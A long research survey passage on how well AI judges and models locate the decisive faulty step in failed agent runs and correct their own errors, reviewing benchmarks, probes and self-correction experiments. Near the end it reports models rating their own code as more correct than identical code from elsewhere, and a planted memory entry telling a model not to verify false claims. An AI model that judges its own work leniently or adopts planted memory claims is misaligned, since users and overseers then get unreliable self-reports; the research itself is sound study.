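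Li also argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct. The unaided correction rates are weak evidence for this, because DeepSeek-Chat's 5 out of 30 is too small a sample to distinguish its rate from the other models', and with hints it had the highest rate of the three. The results after three rounds are much better evidence, since DeepSeek-Chat's 20 percent is far below the other models' 68 and 61 percent. But the models weren't correcting answers to the same questions. The 30 problems that DeepSeek-Chat got wrong are likely to be the hardest or most ambiguous of the 500, and the weaker models might have done just as badly on those 30, so the difference in correction rates may be due more to the questions than to the models.

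Li also cites as support a breakdown of errors by type, in which DeepSeek-Chat has more misread problems and faulty logic, while GPT-3.5 Turbo has more calculation slips. The models labelled their own errors, so the breakdown is reliable only if they can diagnose errors correctly, which is the ability being tested. DeepSeek-Chat's shares of 44, 33 and 22 percent also can't come from 30 errors, so some errors must be missing from the count.

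Haiku identified only 15 of its wrong solutions but corrected 43, so it must have corrected at least 28 that it had labeled correct when asked directly. Evidently, solving a problem again can fix an error that the model never detected.

### The decisive step of an agent's run

Agents make the faulty step harder to find, because a run can last more than a hundred steps and several agents may take turns. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failed attempts at everyday research questions, many of which require browsing the web. Of these attempts, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by a program and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

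The task in the benchmark is to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose replacement with a correct step would have made the run succeed. The definition specifies the earliest step because correcting a later mistake can often make the run succeed too. CORRECT took its definition from this benchmark.

Nobody carried out these replacements. Instead, three experts read the logs, which took them 84 hours in all, almost half an hour per run. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. Their guidelines were to choose the agent with the most serious mistake, then one of that agent's steps, and to "allow for some subjectivity". Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators can't check the definition this way, because they have no perfect replacement step and no way to continue the run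 from it. Scores on Who&When therefore measure agreement with experts about the cause, which is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge, the model that reads the run:

- All at once: the judge reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- Step by step: the judge sees the log grow one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
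- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent when it didn't know the correct answer to the question.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
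| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |

The paper's headline figures, 53.5 percent for naming the agent and 14.2 percent for finding the step, are averages that include tests in which the judge knew the answer. The first figure comes from reading everything at once, which was the best method for naming the agent, and the second comes from going step by step, which was the best method for finding the step.

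On the short runs, the judge was at best slightly better than chance at finding the step when it wasn't given the correct answer. All three methods scored below the 19.1 percent given for random guessing, but that figure is probably too high. Most of these runs have ten steps, which fits a later paper's figure of 12.1 percent better. Giving the judge the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy from 15.3 to 25.5 percent on short runs and made no clear difference on long ones. On runs of more than 90 steps, every method scored close to zero.

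### Why naming the agent is easier

In an invented example, a planner, a browsing agent and a calculating agent take ten steps to find out how much a museum's ticket price has risen. At step 3, the browsing agent opens the website of a different museum with a similar name. It reads prices from that site at steps 5, 7 and 9, and the calculating agent subtracts them at step 10. A judge that blames step 9, where the last wrong price appears, names the right agent but the wrong step, because the error began at step 3. Blaming step 3, 5 or 7 would have earned the same credit for the agent. Random guessing would name the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in ten.

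A developer who traces the error to step 9 might write the rule "double-check every price against the page", which would change nothing because the prices did match the page. Tracing it to step 3 would lead to a rule to confirm that the site belongs to the right museum.

In Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, GPT-4o reads each long run all at once and names the right agent 59.8 percent of the time and the right step 6.9 percent of the time. Judges can still be useful for finding which agent is most often at fault. Across all the Magentic-One runs, each of Zhang and colleagues' three methods correctly identified this as the browsing agent. A developer could use that result to decide which agent needs attention, but not what instructions to give it.

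The example also shows why judges tend to choose too late a step. After its first mistake, the agent works from bad information at every step, and the consequences are often easier to see than the mistake. In one run from the benchmark, the browsing agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. It spent the following steps trying to recover and going astray again. Judges of coding agents similarly blamed the edits for ideas the agent had formed earlier, while reading.

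### Progress in 2026

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the origin of an error from its consequences. The system first describes how the task should be done, without looking at what the agents did along the way, so that their mistaken assumptions don't mislead it. It then summarizes the log at several levels of detail and marks suspicious steps. For each pair of suspicious steps, it decides whether the later one builds on the earlier one, corrects it, ignores it or introduces a new error. It keeps up to three candidates, judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure, and then compares the chosen step with the steps around it.

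On the long runs, FALAT found the decisive step 29.1 percent of the time using DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier method that reconstructs a graph of causes, reached 10.3 percent with the same model. The paper's introduction compares 29.1 with 17.0, but 17.0 is CHIEF's score with a different model, MiniMax 2.5, and FALAT scored 25.9 with that model. FALAT's judge decides whether a correction would have made the run succeed by reasoning alone, without rerunning anything, so this check is another diagnosis that could be wrong.

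Newer models have since done about as well with plain prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports their results alongside those of much smaller models. The table below compares the newer models' results with other results on the long runs.

| Method | Model reading the run | Decisive step found | Test runs | Reported by |
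|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 58 | Zhang and colleagues |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.3% | 58 | Rafi and colleagues |
| FALAT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 29.1% | 58 | Rafi and colleagues |
| Plain prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 28 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Plain prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.6% | 28 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Plain prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.7% | 28 | Zheng and colleagues |
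| Plain prompt | Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 28 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Plain prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 28 | Zheng and colleagues |

The percentages are all multiples of one twenty-eighth, which implies 28 test runs. The best and worst of these five models are only four runs apart, so their order means little. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, and newer models may have seen its labels in training. Still, all five score far above GPT-4o. Rafi and colleagues concluded from older models that a stronger model alone isn't enough, and Zheng and colleagues say much the same, but these results suggest that stronger models account for a good deal of the progress. The five models found the decisive step 43 to 52 percent of the time on the short runs, and even the best of them missed it in most of the long runs.

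### Does a model know more than it reports?

Zheng and colleagues mainly asked whether judges fail because they lack the information or because they don't use it. They recorded the internal activity of seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) at the end of each step of a run. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses this activity to score how likely each step is to be the labelled mistake.

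On the long runs, the probes found the right step 18 to 29 percent of the time, while the best of three prompts got 4 to 18 percent from the same models. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They also narrowed it without a probe, using attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. They picked out heads whose attention tended to land on the labelled step in training runs. On new runs, they took a vote among these heads to choose a step and pushed the model's answer towards it. This raised step accuracy above that of the best prompt for every model, to 11 to 29 percent on the long runs.

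The models may not have detected the errors. The probes and the choice of heads both relied on expert labels, which the prompted models were not given. A classifier could learn patterns in these labels without analyzing any particular run. For example, decisive steps tend to come early, at around step 15 of 52 on average in the long runs. A probe trained only on each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the gap comes from such patterns.

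### Methods that need no step labels

Expert labels are expensive, so Yeh and colleagues trained a small network, OAT, without them, using fewer than 100 successful runs. OAT learns how a language model's internal representation of a run normally changes from step to step, then flags the steps of a failed run that depart from that pattern. On Who&When, the three steps it ranked as most unusual included the decisive step in 45.1 percent of runs, compared with 27.5 percent for GPT-5, which could also name several steps.

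However, when most runs have ten steps or fewer, three guesses will often include the error by chance. Of the steps OAT picked, 15.0 percent were right, compared with 13.7 percent of steps picked at random. That rose to 18.4 percent when OAT used a threshold that let the number of flagged steps vary. OAT seems to have learned something about where errors occur, but much less than the 45.1 percent suggests.

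Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues use failed runs instead, without labels for the steps. Their method, SOAP, starts from the fact that most steps even in a failed run are ordinary. It looks for patterns in a model's representations of all the steps and gives a high error score to steps that fit a selected set of these patterns poorly. It then passes some of the blame backwards:

adjusted score of a step = its own score + γ × the average score of the later steps that draw on it

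The model's attention determines how much each later step counts in the average, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much blame moves back. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6 percent of the short runs and 34.5 percent of the long ones. The best of six prompting methods with GPT-5 reached 49.2 percent on the short runs and 25.3 percent on the long ones.

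SOAP isn't entirely free of labels, since Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a labelled fifth of the runs to choose its settings. Passing blame backwards raised accuracy from 39.2 to 47.6 percent on short runs. On long runs, where it should matter most, accuracy rose only from 33.3 to 34.5 percent, a smaller gain than getting one more run right in a test set of 29.

The crude rule of always blaming the longest step was right in 19.5 percent of the long runs and beat four of the six GPT-5 methods. A judge can therefore score about 20 percent on this benchmark's long runs without understanding anything about why they failed.

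### Reading another system's run

Most of these judges read a run that another system produced, so they diagnose errors without any self-knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, GPT-4o judged teams of agents, many of which also ran on GPT-4o. But the prompt presented the log as a conversation to analyse, and the judge had only that text to work from. Its low score doesn't show whether the agent that clicked the wrong link could have identified that mistake itself.

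OAT's original test comes closest to an exception, with OAT reading Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of runs that the same model had produced. The steps OAT flagged matched the annotators' labels 44.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent on Who&When. But OAT was trained on runs from the same collection of tasks as the test runs, and annotators could mark several steps per run as errors, so the higher figure may be unrelated to the model reading its own work.

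## Naming the cause of a failed run

To write a rule, a developer needs an account of what the agent did wrong at a step, not just the step's number. Who&When doesn't grade such accounts, but BenchTrace does. Huang and colleagues, a group in Japan unrelated to the 2023 self-correction experiment, published BenchTrace in May 2026.

### How BenchTrace settles the cause

The 1,821 recorded runs come from six tasks. Four take place in simulated environments: text adventure games (Jericho), household chores (AlfWorld), navigation on a grid (BabyAI) and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). These runs average between 44 and 107 steps. Runs in the other two tasks, shopping online for bundles of products and planning a group trip, average about six steps.

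Huang and colleagues collected the runs from several models in several agent frameworks, and people gave guidance when an agent stopped improving. Huang and colleagues kept a run only if it added a failure not already in the collection. The failures are therefore varied, but the mix differs from what a developer would get from any one agent.

Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then annotated every run. For each failure, they gave a range of steps, a one-sentence cause and a failure mode, a type of mistake from a list for that task. In the adventure games, for example, "feedback blindness" means repeating an action after the game has rejected it. The models also marked up to three failures per run as "core", meaning the failure ended the run or blocked real progress. A human expert settled disagreements about any failure that either model had marked as core.

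The reference diagnosis is therefore either what two models agreed on or what one expert decided. Nobody removed the supposed cause and reran the task. Both annotators also started from the same draft, written by a rule-based program, so they may have agreed more often as a result.

### Three questions about each run

The tested model first says whether the agent's performance has "room for improvement". It then names up to three ranges of steps where better behaviour would have helped most. For the third question, it is given the correct range, told that the agent performed poorly there, and asked to choose the failure mode and describe the mistake in a sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 grades the sentence, giving 1 for the right cause, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a different failure.

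| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a failure | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| Overlap between the steps named and the reference steps (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Chose the reference failure mode, given the right steps | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Average grade for the described cause, given the right steps | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The detection score means little because every run in the collection failed, so "yes" is always the right answer. In the adventure games, the prompt also shows the agent's score beside the maximum. The models had much difficulty only with trip planning, where Qwen3-32B scored 60 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 66 percent. The trip-planning agents had usually completed most of the task, and their mistakes were subtler.

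A test of only failed runs also can't reveal false alarms. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* included ten successful coding runs alongside the failed ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of the ten. Some of those may have been real mistakes that the agent later fixed. But a human annotator reported a mistake in only one of the ten, and Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages as the human, reported none.

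Overlap is the number of steps that two ranges share, divided by the number of steps covered by at least one of them. If the failure runs from step 10 to step 19 and the model names steps 12 to 21, they share 8 of 12 steps and the overlap is 0.67. Huang and colleagues required an overlap of at least 0.6 when they asked the three questions in sequence and dropped a run at its first wrong answer. Each model answered all three correctly for fewer than 30 percent of runs, and wrong diagnoses were the most common reason a run was dropped.

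### Why the judge's grades are higher

GPT-4.1 chose the reference failure mode 56 percent of the time, but its descriptions of the cause scored 0.75 on average. Half marks explain some of the gap. A model could average 0.75 if about 51 percent of its descriptions were fully right and the rest were half right. Qwen3-32B could have averaged 0.60 with as few as 19 percent of its descriptions fully right.

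The labels are also easy to confuse. The annotators used "decision error" in an adventure game to mean trying the correct action at the wrong time or using the right verb on the wrong object. The tested models read only that the agent "made a logically incorrect decision", which fits almost any mistake, so a model could easily describe what happened correctly and still choose the wrong label.

Trip planning has four failure modes, and Qwen3-32B chose the right one 25 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would, while its descriptions received an average grade of 0.13. Many of its correct labels must have come with a wrong explanation, so neither measure is reliable alone. The judge was also one of the two annotators, so it may have graded some answers against its own sentences.

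### Annotators who disagree about the cause

The two annotators often chose different failure modes for the same failure. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In BenchTrace it ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. If chance alone produced 30 percent agreement, a score of 0.23 would mean that the annotators agreed on 46 percent of failures, and 0.64 would mean 75 percent. Huang and colleagues calculated the score only for failures that both annotators had marked as core and placed at roughly the same steps, so it leaves out disagreements about which failures were core.

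| Task | Runs | Annotators' agreement (κ) | GPT-4.1, right failure mode | GPT-4.1, average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 446 | 0.23 | 59.3% | 0.77 |
| Adventure games | 242 | 0.30 | 43.8% | 0.74 |
| Household chores | 451 | 0.40 | 46.8% | 0.79 |
| Trip planning | 91 | 0.43 | 37.2% | 0.29 |
| Science experiments | 275 | 0.53 | 69.5% | 0.76 |
| Online shopping | 316 | 0.64 | 64.3% | 0.81 |

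GPT-4.1 matched the reference label most often on the two tasks where the annotators agreed most. Its grades were similar on every task except trip planning. This suggests that some of its "wrong" labels in the adventure games and household chores are due more to unclear categories than to bad diagnoses, though six tasks are too few to be sure.

Human labels aren't definitive either. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* tested ten steps that its human annotator had blamed, by restarting the agent many times from just before and just after each one. At five of the ten, the agent's chance of success didn't drop.

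Newer models also disagree. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 read the same 20 failed runs of a financial research agent. Any two of them chose the same decisive event in only 9 to 12 runs. They agreed more on the general source of the failures, and each attributed 14 to 18 of the 20 to the agent's underlying model rather than its tools or data. In a separate check on 18 other runs, Claude Opus 5 used four error categories that Claude Sonnet 5 did not use in any of its readings.

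Without reference labels, developers can ask another model to check each analysis. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) did this for about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models. An analyst model read each wrong answer alongside a reference answer or other models' correct answers, when available, and named the first major error. A second model accepted about 91 percent of the analyses it checked. But when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's prompt and compared 100 cases by hand, the analyst had named a different error in 25 of them.

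If each wrong answer has only one first major error, at least one of the two analyses is wrong in each of those 25 cases. That makes at least 12.5 percent of the 200 analyses wrong, more than the 9 percent that the checking model rejected. The true figure could be much higher, because two analyses can agree and both be wrong. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues explain the disagreements differently, saying that one mistake can have several fair descriptions. A model that writes "mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome" has a fact wrong, but it may also have confused the roles of two molecules. The choice of description still matters to someone writing a rule, because "check facts" and "keep the roles of similar molecules apart" are different instructions.

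### Newer models on longer runs

Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 were already dated when BenchTrace appeared. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges of 1,243 failed web searches by eight open models. The judges knew that each run had failed but not the correct answer. They had to choose among six causes, such as never looking in the right place, ignoring a condition in the question, or handling candidate answers badly, and name the step where the run went wrong. A step counted as correct if it fell within a short range marked by an expert.

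| Judge | Right cause, single reading | Right cause and place, single reading | Right cause, SearchAuditor | Right cause and place, SearchAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 32.9% | 54.8% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.6% | 28.2% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.6% | 25.3% | 44.2% | 30.6% |

SearchAuditor has the same model read the run in three ways, then resolve any disagreements by rechecking the evidence. This helped every judge a little. For comparison, a judge that always named badly handled candidates, the most common cause, would be right 27 percent of the time. Only one annotator labelled each run, so there is no measure of how much experts would have agreed.

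One reason for the low scores is that the model judging a run stops reading it too soon. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a median length of 286,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The same two models then had to identify the type of failure. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 on its overlap with the types that human annotators accepted.

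Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on its first reading. It scored 0.61 after three further prompts to challenge its answer and open files it hadn't read, but only 0.48 after a plain request to reconsider. GPT-5.5 rose from 0.36 to 0.57 with either kind of prompt, so the instruction to keep searching made no difference for that model.

In one of these runs, an agent had to schedule a "Film Production Day", invite a friend and reschedule if the friend couldn't come. The friend never replied. Claude Opus 4.8 blamed the agent for giving up after about three seconds. The model then opened a configuration file and a log, which showed that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the environment had sent nothing. A rule based on the first diagnosis would have needlessly required the agent to wait longer.

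On its first reading, Claude Opus 4.8 recognized only 5 percent of the failures that annotators traced to a defect in the benchmark. After one further prompt, it recognized 50 percent, and it never wrongly attributed a failure to the benchmark.

A stronger model didn't clearly do better. On TRAIL, an older collection of 148 runs, Raj and colleagues gave several models the same prompts to keep searching. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.505 and the more capable Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498. Four repeats with Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 0.505 to 0.543, so the gap between the other two could easily be noise. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, found something similar with older models and failures they had planted. GPT-4o picked the planted failure type from ten options 20.6 percent of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 18.2 percent of the time. None of these experiments includes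 the best models of December 2026.

### Whether a correct diagnosis changes behaviour

For the second half of BenchTrace, Huang and colleagues showed an agent a past run containing a failure, sometimes followed by up to nine runs without that type of failure. The agent then took over another run just before a similar failure was due, and a program checked whether the failure happened again. The table covers failures confined to a single step.

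| What the model got right about the earlier run | Cases | Avoided the failure | Avoided it in all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the failure | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% |
| Noticed and located it | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Noticed, located and explained it | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The difference in the first row isn't statistically significant, but the other two are.

These are correlations, and differences between the tasks could produce part of them. With Qwen3-32B, an agent that carried nothing over from earlier runs avoided the failure 15 percent of the time in household chores and 58 percent in online shopping. Pooling such different tasks can create or hide a link between diagnosis and avoidance. The graded diagnoses were also answers to test questions, whereas the agents learned in their own ways, some by looking up old runs. GPT-4.1 diagnosed failures better than Qwen3-32B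 but wasn't much better at avoiding them on the two tasks where both models took this test.

A diagnosis can also be correct for its own run but too narrow to help elsewhere. After a detective game, one agent noted that it should go north from the chief's office and stay out of the restaurant. Another set of notes on the same game included advice to read any documents the agent acquired, which is useful in other games too. When agents were tested immediately after a lesson from a different game, all six kinds of learning agent scored lower than the agent that learned nothing, mostly by a few points. When nine other runs came between the lesson and the test, four of the six scored slightly higher than the agent that learned nothing.

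Huang and colleagues also conclude that agents forget, because avoidance in the adventure games fell as more runs came between the lesson and the test. But avoidance fell for the agent with no memory too, from 23.3 to 8.3 percent in one comparison, so the later test cases may have been harder.

Liang and colleagues have stronger evidence because they intervened. They had GPT-5.5 diagnose 213 failed searches by the open model Kimi-K2.6. Kimi then resumed from the step that GPT-5.5 had blamed, with the proposed repair added as a message. It reached the right answer in 17.4 percent of cases with SearchAuditor's repairs, 5.6 percent with only a general hint to think carefully at the same step, and 9.4 percent when it started again from scratch. Resuming from the blamed step was evidently not enough by itself. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the repair,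 because the repair message contained specific instructions and the hint contained none.

Repairs based on GPT-5.5's single reading fixed only 4.2 percent, fewer than starting again did. Yet on the 1,243 labelled runs, the single reading found the right cause and place almost as often as SearchAuditor, 33 percent versus 38 percent. The two tests used different questions, but a fourfold difference in repairs is hard to explain by a five-point difference in agreement with experts. Scores against reference labels may therefore be a poor guide to which diagnoses will help an agent.

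## Whether a model knows its own errors better than an outsider does

Most of the judges in the failure-attribution experiments read runs that another system had produced. A developer who wants a model to write rules from its own mistakes needs to know whether the model would diagnose them better or worse than such a judge. Either seems possible. Whatever misled the model while it was answering may mislead it again when it checks, but its internal activity may also carry information that an outside model can't get from the text, such as how uncertain the answer was.

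A language model has no memory of writing a sentence beyond the text and the internal activity that the text produces. If an experimenter inserts a sentence into the model's side of a conversation, the model processes it much as if it had written it. Researchers can therefore plant an error there and compare the model's response with its response to the same error from someone else. However, the model might never have made the planted error itself, so it is unclear whether the error counts as the model's own.

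### The same error in two places

A model that does not correct an error may lack the knowledge to do so, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. To separate these explanations, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models problems with a wrong answer placed either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, which the model then continued. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same "3" was in its own turn, it stopped without comment.

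The test used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors, and 448 harder maths solutions containing genuine errors by language models. Tsui measured the gap as follows:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. This figure is the relative drop in accuracy when the error moved from the user's message to the model's own turn, not the share of errors the models left uncorrected. Results for two closed models show the difference between these two measures.

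| Model | Problems | Accuracy, error in user's message | Accuracy, error in own turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 99.7% | 42.7% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | School maths | 97.4% | 65.5% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder maths | 87.7% | 57.6% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82.2% | 69.2% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | School maths | 88.4% | 32.8% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder maths | 38.2% | 8.0% | 79% |

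On the harder maths, Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 8 percent of the errors in its own turn and 38 percent of those in the user's message. Its blind spot, the relative drop from the second rate to the first, was 79 percent.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn cut the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7 to 86.8 percent, slightly above its 84.3 percent with reasoning on. "Wait" contains no information about the error, so these models must already have been able to solve the problems.

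Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used collections of example conversations, the typical answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", because people prefer to demonstrate polished answers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0 percent.

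However, Tsui scores only the final answer. A model replying to a user can get the sum right by solving it from scratch, without examining the user's error. A model continuing its own turn has already given an answer, and nothing prompts it to try again. The gap may therefore depend less on whose error it is than on whether the model solves the sum again.

### Changing only the label

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026; not the IterAlign group) dealt with this in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by asking for a check every time. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept the problems where the model continued for two turns without correcting the claim. They then told the model to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result.

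In the baseline, the model received only this instruction. In the other conditions, it also received a second, exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. A judge model decided whether the reply explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the share of replies that did, with about 30 problems per row.

| Model and problems | Audit only | User's message | Calculator | Memory |
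|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and problem type, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model flagged errors. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B was one of the two exceptions because it already flagged most of the errors. DeepSeek R1 flagged all of them under every label.

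Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points, so the attention that a second copy draws to the claim doesn't seem to explain the whole increase. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the copy in neutral marks that named no source, Qwen2.5-72B's rate rose from 17 to 40 percent. The memory label raised it to 70 percent. A little under half of the increase thus came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and the rest from attributing it to an outside source. A general warning that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help the model, which flagged the planted claim in 3 percent of cases.

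The labels made little difference to the final answers. Models often reached the right result under the plain audit instruction too, without mentioning the wrong claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models can check a claim but have not learned to treat part of their own reasoning as something separate that they can reject. Even when a model works around an error, if it doesn't mention the error, there is no record from which to write a rule.

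Labeling a claim as coming from outside is also a limited safeguard. On problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly, it adopted a false claim 83 percent of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, and at most 3 percent of the time when the same claim had an outside label. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised the rate for the labeled claim to 70 percent.

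### Planted errors and real ones

The models often failed to correct planted errors that they were able to correct. The evidence suggests that their training made them unlikely to start a correction. Nothing suggests that they were reluctant, so "willingness" is a loose word for what they lacked.

The results were different for real errors. Tsui collected mistakes that three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) had made and not corrected, then presented each one to the same model in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the collection. Excluding olympiad-level problems from one collection raised its range to 10–13 percent. Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch, since a model might have the knowledge but not use it when replying to a user. Still, presenting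 the error as the user's didn't help in roughly nine in ten cases, most likely because the model couldn't solve the problem.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch because they are often ones the model would not make. A model that reliably answers 2 to 1 + 1 can easily reject 3 once prompted to check. A real error is usually the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability, and it may well do so again when it checks.

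In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice on planted errors prepares a model for real ones. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve small Sudoku puzzles step by step. In a fifth of the training examples, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They did not train the models to produce the wrong steps.

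To test the trained models, they cut solutions off just after the first error and had the models continue. Some of the errors came from the same error-inserting program. Others were natural mistakes by a model that had the same starting point but was trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Recognized inserted errors | Recognized natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
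| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, on multiplication, Qwen corrected 99 percent of the inserted errors but only 40 percent of the natural ones. Unfamiliarity with the errors can't fully explain this gap, because when Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 inserted errors for each of 100 natural multiplication mistakes, at least 95 percent of the natural mistakes appeared exactly among them. The models had learned to spot such errors in random places, but not where a similar model tends to make them.

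These are toy tasks and very small models, but the result casts doubt on how far Tsui's improvement from training on reasoning examples would carry over to a model's own errors, because that test included none.

A model may also judge its own output too kindly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate code as more correct when it appears in their own turn than when they see the same code in a new context, and that more reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias. Models can also be too harsh on their own work. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) found that self-review flagged more errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers and didn't significantly improve accuracy.

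### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity could give it an advantage over an outsider, even if its comments on its own work are poor. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. The model then saw each answer again, judged whether it was right, and gave a second answer.

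Accuracy rose from 75.5 to 79.2 percent, unlike in most experiments on unaided revision. Gemma confirmed 98 percent of its right answers, which left few that revision could make wrong, but it also confirmed 68 percent of its wrong answers.

Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's internal activity at the line break straight after its answer, before it had processed the request to check that answer. They trained a probe on this activity and tested how well it predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen rejected answer above a randomly chosen one that was not rejected. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The probe scored 0.96, while the best prediction from Gemma's visible outputs, including its stated confidence, scored 0.72.

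The probe predicted Gemma's verdict, so the 0.96 means that the verdict was largely settled before anyone asked for it. It doesn't mean that Gemma internally recognized nearly all its mistakes, because the verdict was wrong for most of them.

The internal activity also contained some information about whether a correction would succeed. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence barely predicted which ones, with a score of 0.52. The probe scored 0.61, which is still weak, but it scored 0.77 on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

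To find out whether Gemma uses this activity, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the representation of the answer. The model almost completely lost its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone recovered up to 74 percent of that ability. Removing only the activity at the line break did not reduce the ability, apparently because the last word of the answer carries much of the same information.

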